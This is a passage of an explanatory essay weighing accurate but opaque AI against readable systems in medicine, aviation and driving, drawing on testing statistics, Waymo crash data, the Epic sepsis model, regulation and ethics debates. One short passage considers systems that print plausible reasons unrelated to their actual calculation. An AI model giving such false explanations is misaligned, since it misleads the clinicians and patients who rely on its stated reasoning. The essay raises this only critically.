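These cases are famous because they ended badly, so counting them doesn't show that people and machines are equally to blame. When a pilot overrules a faulty system and lands normally, there may be no public inquiry or even a record of what happened.

Suppose two airlines each suffer ten crashes because an automatic system made an error and the crew didn't correct it. At the first airline, the system made ten errors and the crews caught none. At the second, it made 1,000 errors and the crews caught and repaired 990. An investigator who studied only the crashes would see ten accidents at each airline, even though dc, the share of errors that crews caught and repaired, is zero at the first and 99% at the second. If the crews couldn't correct the system, the first airline would still have ten crashes, but the second would have 1,000.

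The bias also runs the other way. Operators can wrongly overrule a correct machine without doing any harm, as they did at Davis-Besse, and this may happen thousands of times. Ten accidents caused by overruling could come from 20 wrong overrides, a disaster rate of one in two, or from 20,000, a rate of one in 2,000. A hospital deciding how much freedom to give its staff would need to know that rate, and it couldn't work it out from the ten accident reports.

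Simulations can estimate what a different action would have done in a particular accident. Eurocontrol's simulation showed that following TCAS II would have saved both aircraft at Überlingen, and Volvo's suggested that its own braking system would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. Neither simulation can establish how often crews or drivers prevent accidents by acting against the machine.

Organisations can record some of the missing cases. For about ten seconds after taking over one of Uber's test cars, a driver could tap "Critical" on a tablet if the situation had been potentially hazardous, or "Autonomy" if the car had merely behaved oddly. With enough of these reports, a company could begin to estimate how often its drivers prevented a crash. But a driver who takes over can't know whether the car would have braked by itself a moment later, so engineers would have to replay each event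 in simulation. The reports would also miss any hazard the driver didn't notice.

A human correction may be worth making even if it causes a crash. The NTSB mentions an earlier incident in which a driver took control of an Uber test car to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. If the driver prevented a head-on collision, the intervention succeeded, even though it would look harmful in a list of crashes.

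These accidents also don't let us compare a readable system with an opaque one doing the same job. The pilots in the 737 MAX crashes lacked an explanation, but their planes also had a badly designed function and a faulty sensor. The driver in Tempe got no timely alert and was not in the habit of watching the road. Investigators can usually show that several things had to go wrong together, so it is hard to say how much difference readability alone would have made.

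A randomised trial avoids several of these problems because it counts ordinary cases as well as disasters. The Copenhagen trial of emergency calls tested an opaque tool this way. To test readability, a hospital or airline would need another group whose alerts came with reasons, and if deaths were rare, it would have to follow a very large number of cases. Nobody could run such a trial on real passengers for a system like TCAS II, which acts only when a collision is seconds away.

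## Can testing alone show that an opaque system is safe enough?

When nobody can run a randomised trial, people have to judge an opaque system mainly by how often it fails in tests. A hospital, for example, can count a dosing program's mistakes without knowing how the program works. But if failures are rare, a test record with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose the program gets n patients right in a row, and each patient is an independent trial with the same chance p of a fatal error. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that still fits the clean record reasonably well, set that chance to 5%:

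(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3/n. If the rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have turned up at least one error. A hospital that tests the system on 1,000 patients without an error can claim a rate below three in a thousand. A single error would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

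Testing alone is good enough for some life-critical work. The robot in the Montreal vote would need about 20 operations without a death to show that its failure rate is below the surgeon's 15%, and about 150 to show that it is below 2%. A robot whose true rate was exactly 2% would pass the second test only one time in 20, so a longer trial that counts deaths would be better. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions robotic surgery as a case where even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk, because human surgeons fail fairly often.

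### A billion hours

Aircraft need to be far more reliable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most often quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one unit running day and night. A thousand units would need 340 years. The target is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

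*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

One way around the problem might be to predict a program's eventual reliability from how quickly it improves as engineers fix its bugs, but finding enough bugs can take too long. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

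Another idea is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never meet still make mistakes in the same places. Testing can't rule out these shared failures in very reliable software. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure.

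Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a perfect test. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%. Expecting much better odds requires a reason from outside the test. In one example, someone who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must believe the system has roughly that chance before testing begins. Knowing how the system works might justify that belief, which is the best argument for readability that follows from this mathematics.

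### Waymo's mileage

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, so they would need to drive even farther. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than people, with a good chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

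Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. Waymo, a robotaxi company, has collected most of its evidence after release, while carrying passengers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of the 275 million in the simplest calculation. The table compares its crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the rates and differences Waymo reports.

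| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

With this many crashes to compare, chance can't explain the difference in injuries. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found almost the same reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, 92%. Even with only three serious crashes, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99% if the figure for human drivers is right.

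Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and the figures can't yet show whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. A fleet no safer than people would therefore have a 5% chance of having no deaths and a 20% chance of having at most one. This comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways, which Waymo's benchmark leaves out. Deaths probably fall when serious injuries do, but a rare disaster could have a different cause from an everyday crash, such as a faulty update that reaches every car on the same night.

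The comparison also covers only some kinds of driving. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no significant snow and that it could not adjust for time of day, even though crashes are more common late at night. It also compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. However, the human figures for serious crashes include only those police recorded, so Waymo's real advantage may be larger.

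Waymo makes the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal safety regulator and that other researchers can check. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes when its cars had driven 96 million miles. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, which had nothing to do with the driving software.

Testing is also harder to rely on because the software keeps changing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can show that a fix was good. An older version's miles are therefore weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

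Waymo is still the closest case here to a counterexample to the strong form of the thesis. Its cars rely heavily on neural networks and have no human supervisor on board, and serious injuries are much rarer than with human drivers. This doesn't refute the strong form, because there is no readable self-driving system to compare the cars with.

### When a good record doesn't carry over

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases will be like the test cases. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

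Even if nothing changes after testing, a test may include too few people with a rare condition to show that a system is safe for them. Suppose a hospital tests a program on 30,000 patients and sees no fatal errors, so it can claim a fatal error rate below one in 10,000. If one patient in 1,000 has a clotting disorder, the test included only about 30 of them. For those patients, the hospital can claim only that the rate is below about one in ten.

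The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known medical example of a system whose test results did not carry over to a new hospital. Epic, which sells electronic health records to many US hospitals, built the model to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs, the measure used for the pneumonia models, of between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert setting studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

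Part of the problem was probably that the model's inputs included signs that doctors already suspected an infection, such as orders for antibiotics. A model can score well in a test by detecting that treatment has begun, but by then the warning is of little use. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect at the same hospital. The AUC, for which 0.50 is no better than chance, was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they stopped before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they stopped before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

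The Epic model was a form of logistic regression, not a neural network, so its opacity came mostly from commercial secrecy. If Epic had published the full model, an outside doctor could have seen antibiotic orders among the inputs and questioned them, which might have exposed the mistake in an afternoon. More testing on the same kind of data would have repeated it.

In 2022 Epic changed the model's inputs and its definition of sepsis, and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients, so the 2021 figures don't describe the current version. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI sepsis tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The lesson about testing still holds. Michigan found the weakness by testing, but it had to use its own patients and check when during the stay each prediction arrived.

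### Does reading do any better?

Defenders of opaque systems can fairly reply that nobody can establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate by reading a system either. Most of the software that worried Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, was ordinary code that engineers could read line by line. The 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment were readable too, and they still shared faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A reviewer could easily miss such a fault, because the code looks right for nearly every input.

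A plausible explanation of how something works can also be wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island had a sensible theory of why the water level was rising, and they damaged the reactor by acting on it. A doctor who read the asthma rule in the pneumonia project could have thought of a convincing but mistaken medical reason for it.

Confidence in judging a system's safety by reading it also depends on a track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. For someone with no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The same formula would apply to a team of inspectors. If they had approved ten readable systems and all ten had proved safe enough, the chance that they were wrong about the eleventh would be one in 12, far higher than one in a billion.

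Reading and testing tend to find different faults. A tester will probably miss a fault that appears once in a million cases, but a reader can find it if it comes from a visible rule. The reader may miss a fault that comes from an unexpected combination of sensible rules, which a tester could find by chance. Littlewood and Strigini found that evidence of a good development process, followed by a long test without failures, justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

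### What proof adds

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has some property for every permitted input, which neither testing nor ordinary reading can do. Suppose a program calculates a dose in milligrams as 5 + 0.1 × weight − 2 × kidney stage, and accepts weights from 40 to 120 kg and stages from 0 to 3. The dose is highest at 120 kg and stage 0, where it is 5 + 12 − 0 = 17 mg. This proves that the program can never recommend more than 17 mg, whereas testing it on a million patients would show only that none of those patients' doses exceeded that limit.

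Proof can work on networks that nobody can read. In a common type of neural network, each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, so 300 units can combine in up to 2³⁰⁰ ways. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of networks this size in *Reluplex*. The networks stood in for the lookup tables in a version of ACAS X for drones. Their software avoided checking most combinations by showing that they could not occur or did not matter. Whether proof is feasible therefore depends more on a system's size and structure than on whether an operator can follow it. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. Networks that recognise pedestrians have millions of connections or more, and researchers can usually prove only narrow properties of them, such as that a slight change in brightness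 won't alter the answer.

A proof also requires someone to write down what the system should do. That is easy for a maximum dose, but nobody has a formula that distinguishes every pedestrian from every bicycle. Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a proof applies to a formal description of the machine, not to the machine itself. Boeing's engineers could have correctly proved that MCAS pushed the nose down whenever the sensor reading was too high, and the Lion Air aircraft would still have crashed because the reading was false.

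In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where it already did. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that the main code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. That code has fewer than 10,000 lines, and the proof assumes that the hardware works.

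One way to use proof with an opaque system is to put something simpler beside it. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the design of a system can make its reliability much easier to calculate. In the usual example, a complex channel does the main job and a second channel, simple enough that it may contain no faults at all, can also bring the system to safety. If A is the complex channel and B the simple one, then

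P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

If 3,000 simulated emergencies show that A fails less than once in 1,000, and engineers have good grounds to put the chance of any fault in B at one in 1,000, the chance that both fail in an emergency is below one in a million. Showing this by testing the whole system would have taken three million emergencies. The estimate for B is still a judgement, but proof and careful reading can support it.

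This arrangement lets people keep an accurate opaque system and requires only the part where they need readability most to be readable. It works well if the safe action is simple, such as shutting down a reactor. It helps less with a dosing program, because a fixed maximum can't stop an ordinary dose that is wrong for a particular patient.

### What regulators accept

Safety standards already combine several kinds of evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that such testing can almost never demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's target of one failure per billion hours excludes software faults. Regulators instead judge aircraft software largely by how its developers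 specified, wrote and checked it.

US law gives readable medical software an advantage. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so it doesn't need FDA review. Among other conditions, the clinician must be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and not have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however readable it is. In guidance from 2022, the FDA also excluded software for urgent decisions from this exemption, partly because clinicians may not have time to review its reasons and tend to rely too heavily on it. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026, but the statute still requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for the recommendations.

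Opaque software can reach patients if its maker shows that it performs well enough. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, in which the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. Its error rate was far above one in a billion, but patients with a negative result are supposed to come back in a year, so there is often another chance to catch a missed case. A regulator would learn much less from a study of the same size about a machine whose first mistake could be fatal.

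The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for high-risk systems, and meeting one doesn't excuse a developer from the others. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it properly, along with instructions that state its accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires human oversight, even for a very accurate system, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. However, Article 13 doesn't say that an operator must be able to follow every step of the system's computation, so a neural network with good documentation could comply.

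The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, which include sorting emergency calls, as Copenhagen's network did. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists a crew or works alongside it. Engineers can trace each piece of code in conventional aircraft software to a requirement, but they can't do this for individual weights in a neural network. EASA therefore asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover them, and test whether the model performs as well on new data as on the training data. The guidance treats explanations for pilots separately from those for engineers and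 investigators, because a pilot may need one in seconds and an investigator can take months. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work.

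## Is it right to give up accuracy for a system that people can question?

Regulators have let opaque software such as IDx-DR reach patients because its makers showed that it performed well. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that good performance matters most in medicine, even if nobody can explain a system's outputs. His essay has become the standard case against giving up accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the subject in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. They found no consensus, but London came up repeatedly as the leading opponent of requiring explanations.

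London begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will hold because engineers understand most of the causes that matter. He argues that medicine is different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain how it works. Doctors are right to use such drugs because trials and experience show that the drugs work.

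His next premise is that tests are often a better guide than explanations when people know little about the causes. In two cases from medicine, anyone could follow the reasoning, but it was wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller breast operations because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more cancer, and dying more often, than those who didn't.

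London's last premise is that less accurate tools harm patients, because they miss diseases and send healthy people for unnecessary tests. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is "concrete assurance" that other benefits to patients will make up for the lost accuracy.

Some readable systems could meet that condition. Suppose a trial found that 170 in 10,000 patients died when doctors used a readable system, and 190 in 10,000 died when they used a more accurate opaque one. London could then accept the readable system, because the trial would supply the assurance he asks for. His argument counts against the strong form of the thesis and a moderate form that rests on a general preference for readability. When nobody has run such a trial, he puts the burden of proof on supporters of the readable system, while Rudin puts it on supporters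 of the black box.

London doesn't think a high score on old records is enough either. He would restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested for, compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards. He thinks the asthma pattern in the pneumonia project was an accurate prediction and was unsuitable only for deciding who needed care.

This is a fair explanation, but the researchers noticed the problem because they read a rule. A trial might have revealed it too, but perhaps only after some patients with asthma had gone home and died.

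### Accuracy that doesn't reach the patient

Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard reply that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that patients benefit, because the benefit depends on what clinicians do with a system's output. The Copenhagen trial, in which an accurate network made no clear difference to what dispatchers recognised, fits this point. Hatherley and his colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm even after seeing it perform well. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find the algorithm opaque. A less accurate system that clinicians use could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. They suggest that putting accuracy first, regardless of whether clinicians will use the system, may itself be a lethal prejudice.

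Doctors could make fewer mistakes with a readable system than with a more accurate opaque one if they follow the readable system more often. In an invented example, doctors working alone are wrong in 10% of cases, an opaque system in 2% and a readable one in 4%. If doctors follow the opaque system in 60% of cases and rely on themselves in the rest, they are wrong in 5.2% of cases overall. If they follow the readable system in 90% of cases, they are wrong in 4.6%. This assumes that doctors are as likely to follow a system when it is wrong as when it is right.

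However, the advantage depends on how often the doctors follow the opaque system. If training persuaded them to follow it in 90% of cases too, they would be wrong in only 2.8%. The opaque system would give better results if they followed it in more than about 68% of cases. A hospital with a good opaque system and reluctant doctors might therefore do better to train the doctors than to replace the system.

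The argument that readable systems are better because doctors accept them more readily could also be used to defend systems that give false reasons. If doctors trusted a system because it printed plausible reasons that had nothing to do with its calculation, they would follow it more often. Few defenders of readability would want to count those reasons in the system's favour.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also think clinicians may be justified in preferring systems they can interpret, since they have to fit each output to a particular patient. They cite interviews in which some pathologists cared less about accuracy because they wanted AI mainly to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge for themselves. If this preference is justified, a hospital shouldn't try to train clinicians out of it. But the justification depends on whether reading the system's reasons helps clinicians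 make better decisions, and the experiments with nurses, doctors and evaluators gave mixed results at best.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a benefit that an opaque system couldn't provide even if every doctor obeyed it. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into why ethnicity matters and learns that people of this ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked. Following an opaque model's recommendation would have helped this patient just as much, but with the transparent model the doctor also learns something she can use for other patients.

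Researchers have learned from models in this way. Lim and colleagues mention work on cardiac arrest in which a model linked patients' outcomes to creatinine, a waste product in the blood that doctors use to judge kidney function. The researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should get a treatment that pumps and oxygenates the blood outside the body. Such a link may not be causal, and London warns that readable models tempt people to assume it is. Lim and colleagues claim only that learning from a model counts in favour of transparency, and they accept that a gain in accuracy could outweigh this benefit.

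### Are drugs a good comparison?

The comparison with lithium conflates how a drug works with why a doctor chose it. She may not know how lithium acts on the brain, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. If an opaque system recommends lithium, she may know neither. Blackman and Veerapen quote a version of this objection and answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the system's training data, much as she would with the people in a drug trial. She could learn from this whether the system had been trained on similar patients, but not that it had relied on a mistyped kidney test.

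Drugs also transfer between hospitals more reliably than software. A tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but a program's inputs change with the cameras, records and habits of the staff. One paper in the review describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs impossible to grade. Blackman and Veerapen consider this a problem of training data and testing that explanations would not solve. They are probably right about this example, since an explanation would not make a poorly lit photograph gradable.

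Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think medical AI is more like an X-ray machine than a drug. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways that its user has to control. By this reasoning, people who use a complex medical AI system should know something about how it works, even if trials have shown that it is effective.

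The comparison supports training users more clearly than it supports making systems readable. A radiographer needs to know that a patient's movement blurs the image, but doesn't need to understand the physics of each exposure. The makers of an opaque system could test it under many conditions and tell users when it fails, such as in poor light. A readable system has the advantage only for failures that nobody has tested for.

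Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers don't have to choose between explaining a system and testing it. Developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial, then test the rest. The researchers add that doctors' ignorance of how some drugs work is arguably a problem to solve rather than a model for new technology. London could agree with both points and still ask how much accuracy patients should lose in the meantime.

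### Trust without understanding

Most people trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. According to a theory of knowledge called reliabilism, they are justified in doing so because eyesight usually produces true beliefs. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a version for computers, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor can have good reason to believe a system's output without following the calculation, if there is good evidence that the system is reliable. That evidence might include technical checks, the system's past record and the judgement of experts.

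If a program has been right about 980 of the last 1,000 similar patients, a doctor who knows this has reason to be about 98% confident in its next answer. But that confidence depends on the next patient being similar too, and the doctor has less chance of noticing a difference without being able to see what the program relies on.

Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability settles what a doctor should do. A program may reliably predict that an operation will give a patient six more months, but the doctor and patient still have to decide whether those months are worth the pain. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma discuss reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

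If reliabilism is right, doctors aren't irrational to believe a well-tested opaque system. But the theory also justifies some trust in a readable system that is almost as reliable, and it provides no way to weigh accuracy against understanding.

### Is it a double standard?

Human reasoning is hard to inspect too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their argument to reject it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that if this is true, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

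Some psychological research supports the first premise. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who point out that judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision. Bonezzi's team thinks people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

People can't inspect a human expert's brain, but they can still learn to predict what she will do. A patient can ask a surgeon what she would do if he were taking a blood thinner, and her answer is usually a good guide to how she would act. Doctors also know from long experience that surgeons make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed. They have much less experience with how neural networks fail, and a network may misread a scan that any trainee could read.

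The second premise is weaker. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. Practical differences between programs and people suggest that a higher standard can be fair. Developers can sometimes build a different program, whereas nobody can redesign a doctor's brain. A program's hidden bias may also affect patients in every hospital that uses it, while one doctor's bias affects only her own patients.

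The double standard argument is most useful when the choice is between a person and a machine, as in the Montreal vote. If the surgeon's reasoning is as hidden as the robot's, opacity is a poor reason to prefer the surgeon. A hospital choosing between an opaque program and a readable one learns little from the fact that doctors are opaque. It has a readable option and only needs to settle how much accuracy it would lose by using it.

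### Who answers for the decision?

Doctors are usually responsible for the treatment they give. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) ask how intensive care doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on AI they don't fully understand. In the worst case, a machine does serious harm and it would be unfair to blame anyone, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

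Suppose an opaque program recommends a fatal dose. The doctor had no reason to doubt the recommendation, the hospital had bought the program after good trials, and the developers couldn't have predicted the error, so nobody was careless. Patients can also die without anyone being careless when they have drug reactions too rare to appear in any trial. A health service can prepare for such deaths by deciding in advance who must investigate, who must warn other hospitals and who must compensate the family. People can carry out these duties even if nobody could have read the program's reasoning beforehand, although the investigation will be harder if nobody can read it afterwards.

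In many cases, someone will be to blame. A hospital might have used the program on children when the developers had tested it only on adults. A doctor might have given ten times the usual dose without checking it. Neither mistake has much to do with whether the program is readable.

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and know enough about what the systems do. They focus mainly on military use. In one of their examples, security staff use an opaque system to flag possible threats, and it flags an unarmed person. The staff check the video, see that he has no weapon and prevent any harm. They don't need to know why the system made the mistake. If the same system controlled an autonomous weapon that was out of contact with its operators, nobody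 could stop the attack.

In this example, the staff can answer for the decision because they have independent evidence, enough time and the power to refuse. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee any of these. The system's reasoning might help when there is no video to check, but it can also be used to shift blame. A hospital could fault a nurse for missing an error in an explanation that was on her screen for four seconds. Holding her responsible would be fair only if she had a realistic chance of catching the error.

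### Does a patient have a claim to reasons?

A patient might deserve an explanation even if it does nothing for her chances of survival. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) defend this view against London. They argue that clinical decisions affect people's health and so must not be arbitrary, which gives patients an ethical claim to a justification. They apply this to scarce treatments such as liver transplants. An accurate system can help doctors get the most benefit from the few livers available, but Rueda and colleagues think an allocation procedure that nobody can explain is unfair however good its results are.

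If one liver is available for two patients and a program gives it to the first, the second might accept the decision if the reason was her heart disease. She would have good grounds to object if the program had lowered her score for missing appointments that the hospital had cancelled. Seeing the reason would let her show that it is mistaken. Otherwise, the hospital can tell her only that the program does well on average, which doesn't answer her complaint.

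London thinks that limiting systems to tasks they have proved accurate at would protect patients from the arbitrary power of experts. The limit would protect them from careless or untested systems, but it would do less for this patient, because a program can be accurate overall and still have treated her unfairly.

The hospital has to weigh her claim against the claims of people who would die if it chose a less accurate program. If the opaque program would save five more patients in every thousand, those five also have a strong claim. They are easy to overlook because nobody can name them, but each could say that being unknown doesn't mean they are owed less. Most people would probably think that saving five lives matters more than giving a thousand patients explanations, but they might not think the same if the program saved only one more patient in a million.

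How much accuracy we would have to give up also depends on what kind of reasons a patient needs. To consent to an operation, she needs to know its likely benefits and risks, but usually not how it works in the body. Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI with idiopathic diseases, which doctors routinely diagnose and treat without knowing their cause. A doctor could honestly tell a patient that a program recommends surgery, that it has been right for 95% of similar patients, and that nobody knows exactly why it recommends surgery for her. She could give informed consent on that basis. The patient who lost the liver needs a different kind of reason, because she wants to challenge a decision that someone else made about her.

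According to the Hastings Center's summary of *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions made with AI. That may be enough for a doctor who has other evidence for the same decision. But approximate explanations serve a patient poorly if she deserves reasons, because she presumably deserves the true ones. If the explanation cited her heart disease when the program had relied on her missed appointments, she would be less able to object than if she had no explanation.

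### What people say they want

Over five days in 2019, the 36 members of two British citizens' juries heard from experts and discussed the choice between accuracy and explanation in AI systems. They then chose between three systems for each of four uses. The table shows their votes, as reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021).

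| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The kidney vote poses a problem for Rueda and colleagues' argument, because kidneys are scarce too and almost every juror was willing to do without an explanation. One group of jurors wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That makes sense for a patient who gets a kidney, but one who is repeatedly passed over might want to know whether the allocation was fair.

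Surveys show a similar pattern. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. People said explanations mattered, especially when the stakes were high. In one study, 261 people rated explanations as more than moderately important even for a system that was 90% accurate. But in two other studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants placed a slider between complete accuracy with no explanation and complete explanation with no accuracy. On average they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high.

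High stakes made people value explanations more, but also made them readier to give explanations up for accuracy. These findings are compatible because a patient facing a dangerous operation has more reason to want an explanation than someone having a routine blood test, and even more reason to want to survive. The slider may also have favoured accuracy, because few people would want a fully explainable system that is never right. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive.

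Clinicians gave similar answers about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 clinicians in Britain. Most said they wouldn't necessarily need to understand how a future AI system reached its conclusions if it was highly accurate. One said that in practice "I actually want to know less", because staff already had too much to take in. A few wanted explanations so they could learn the system's weaknesses or reassure patients.

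Most of these clinicians distrusted their current ECG software, largely because it made many mistakes. This is some evidence against the prediction that clinicians will reject accurate systems for being opaque. But the sample was small, and the researchers found participants through mailing lists and word of mouth. Also, a doctor who says in an interview that she would trust an accurate machine may still overrule it when it contradicts her about a patient.

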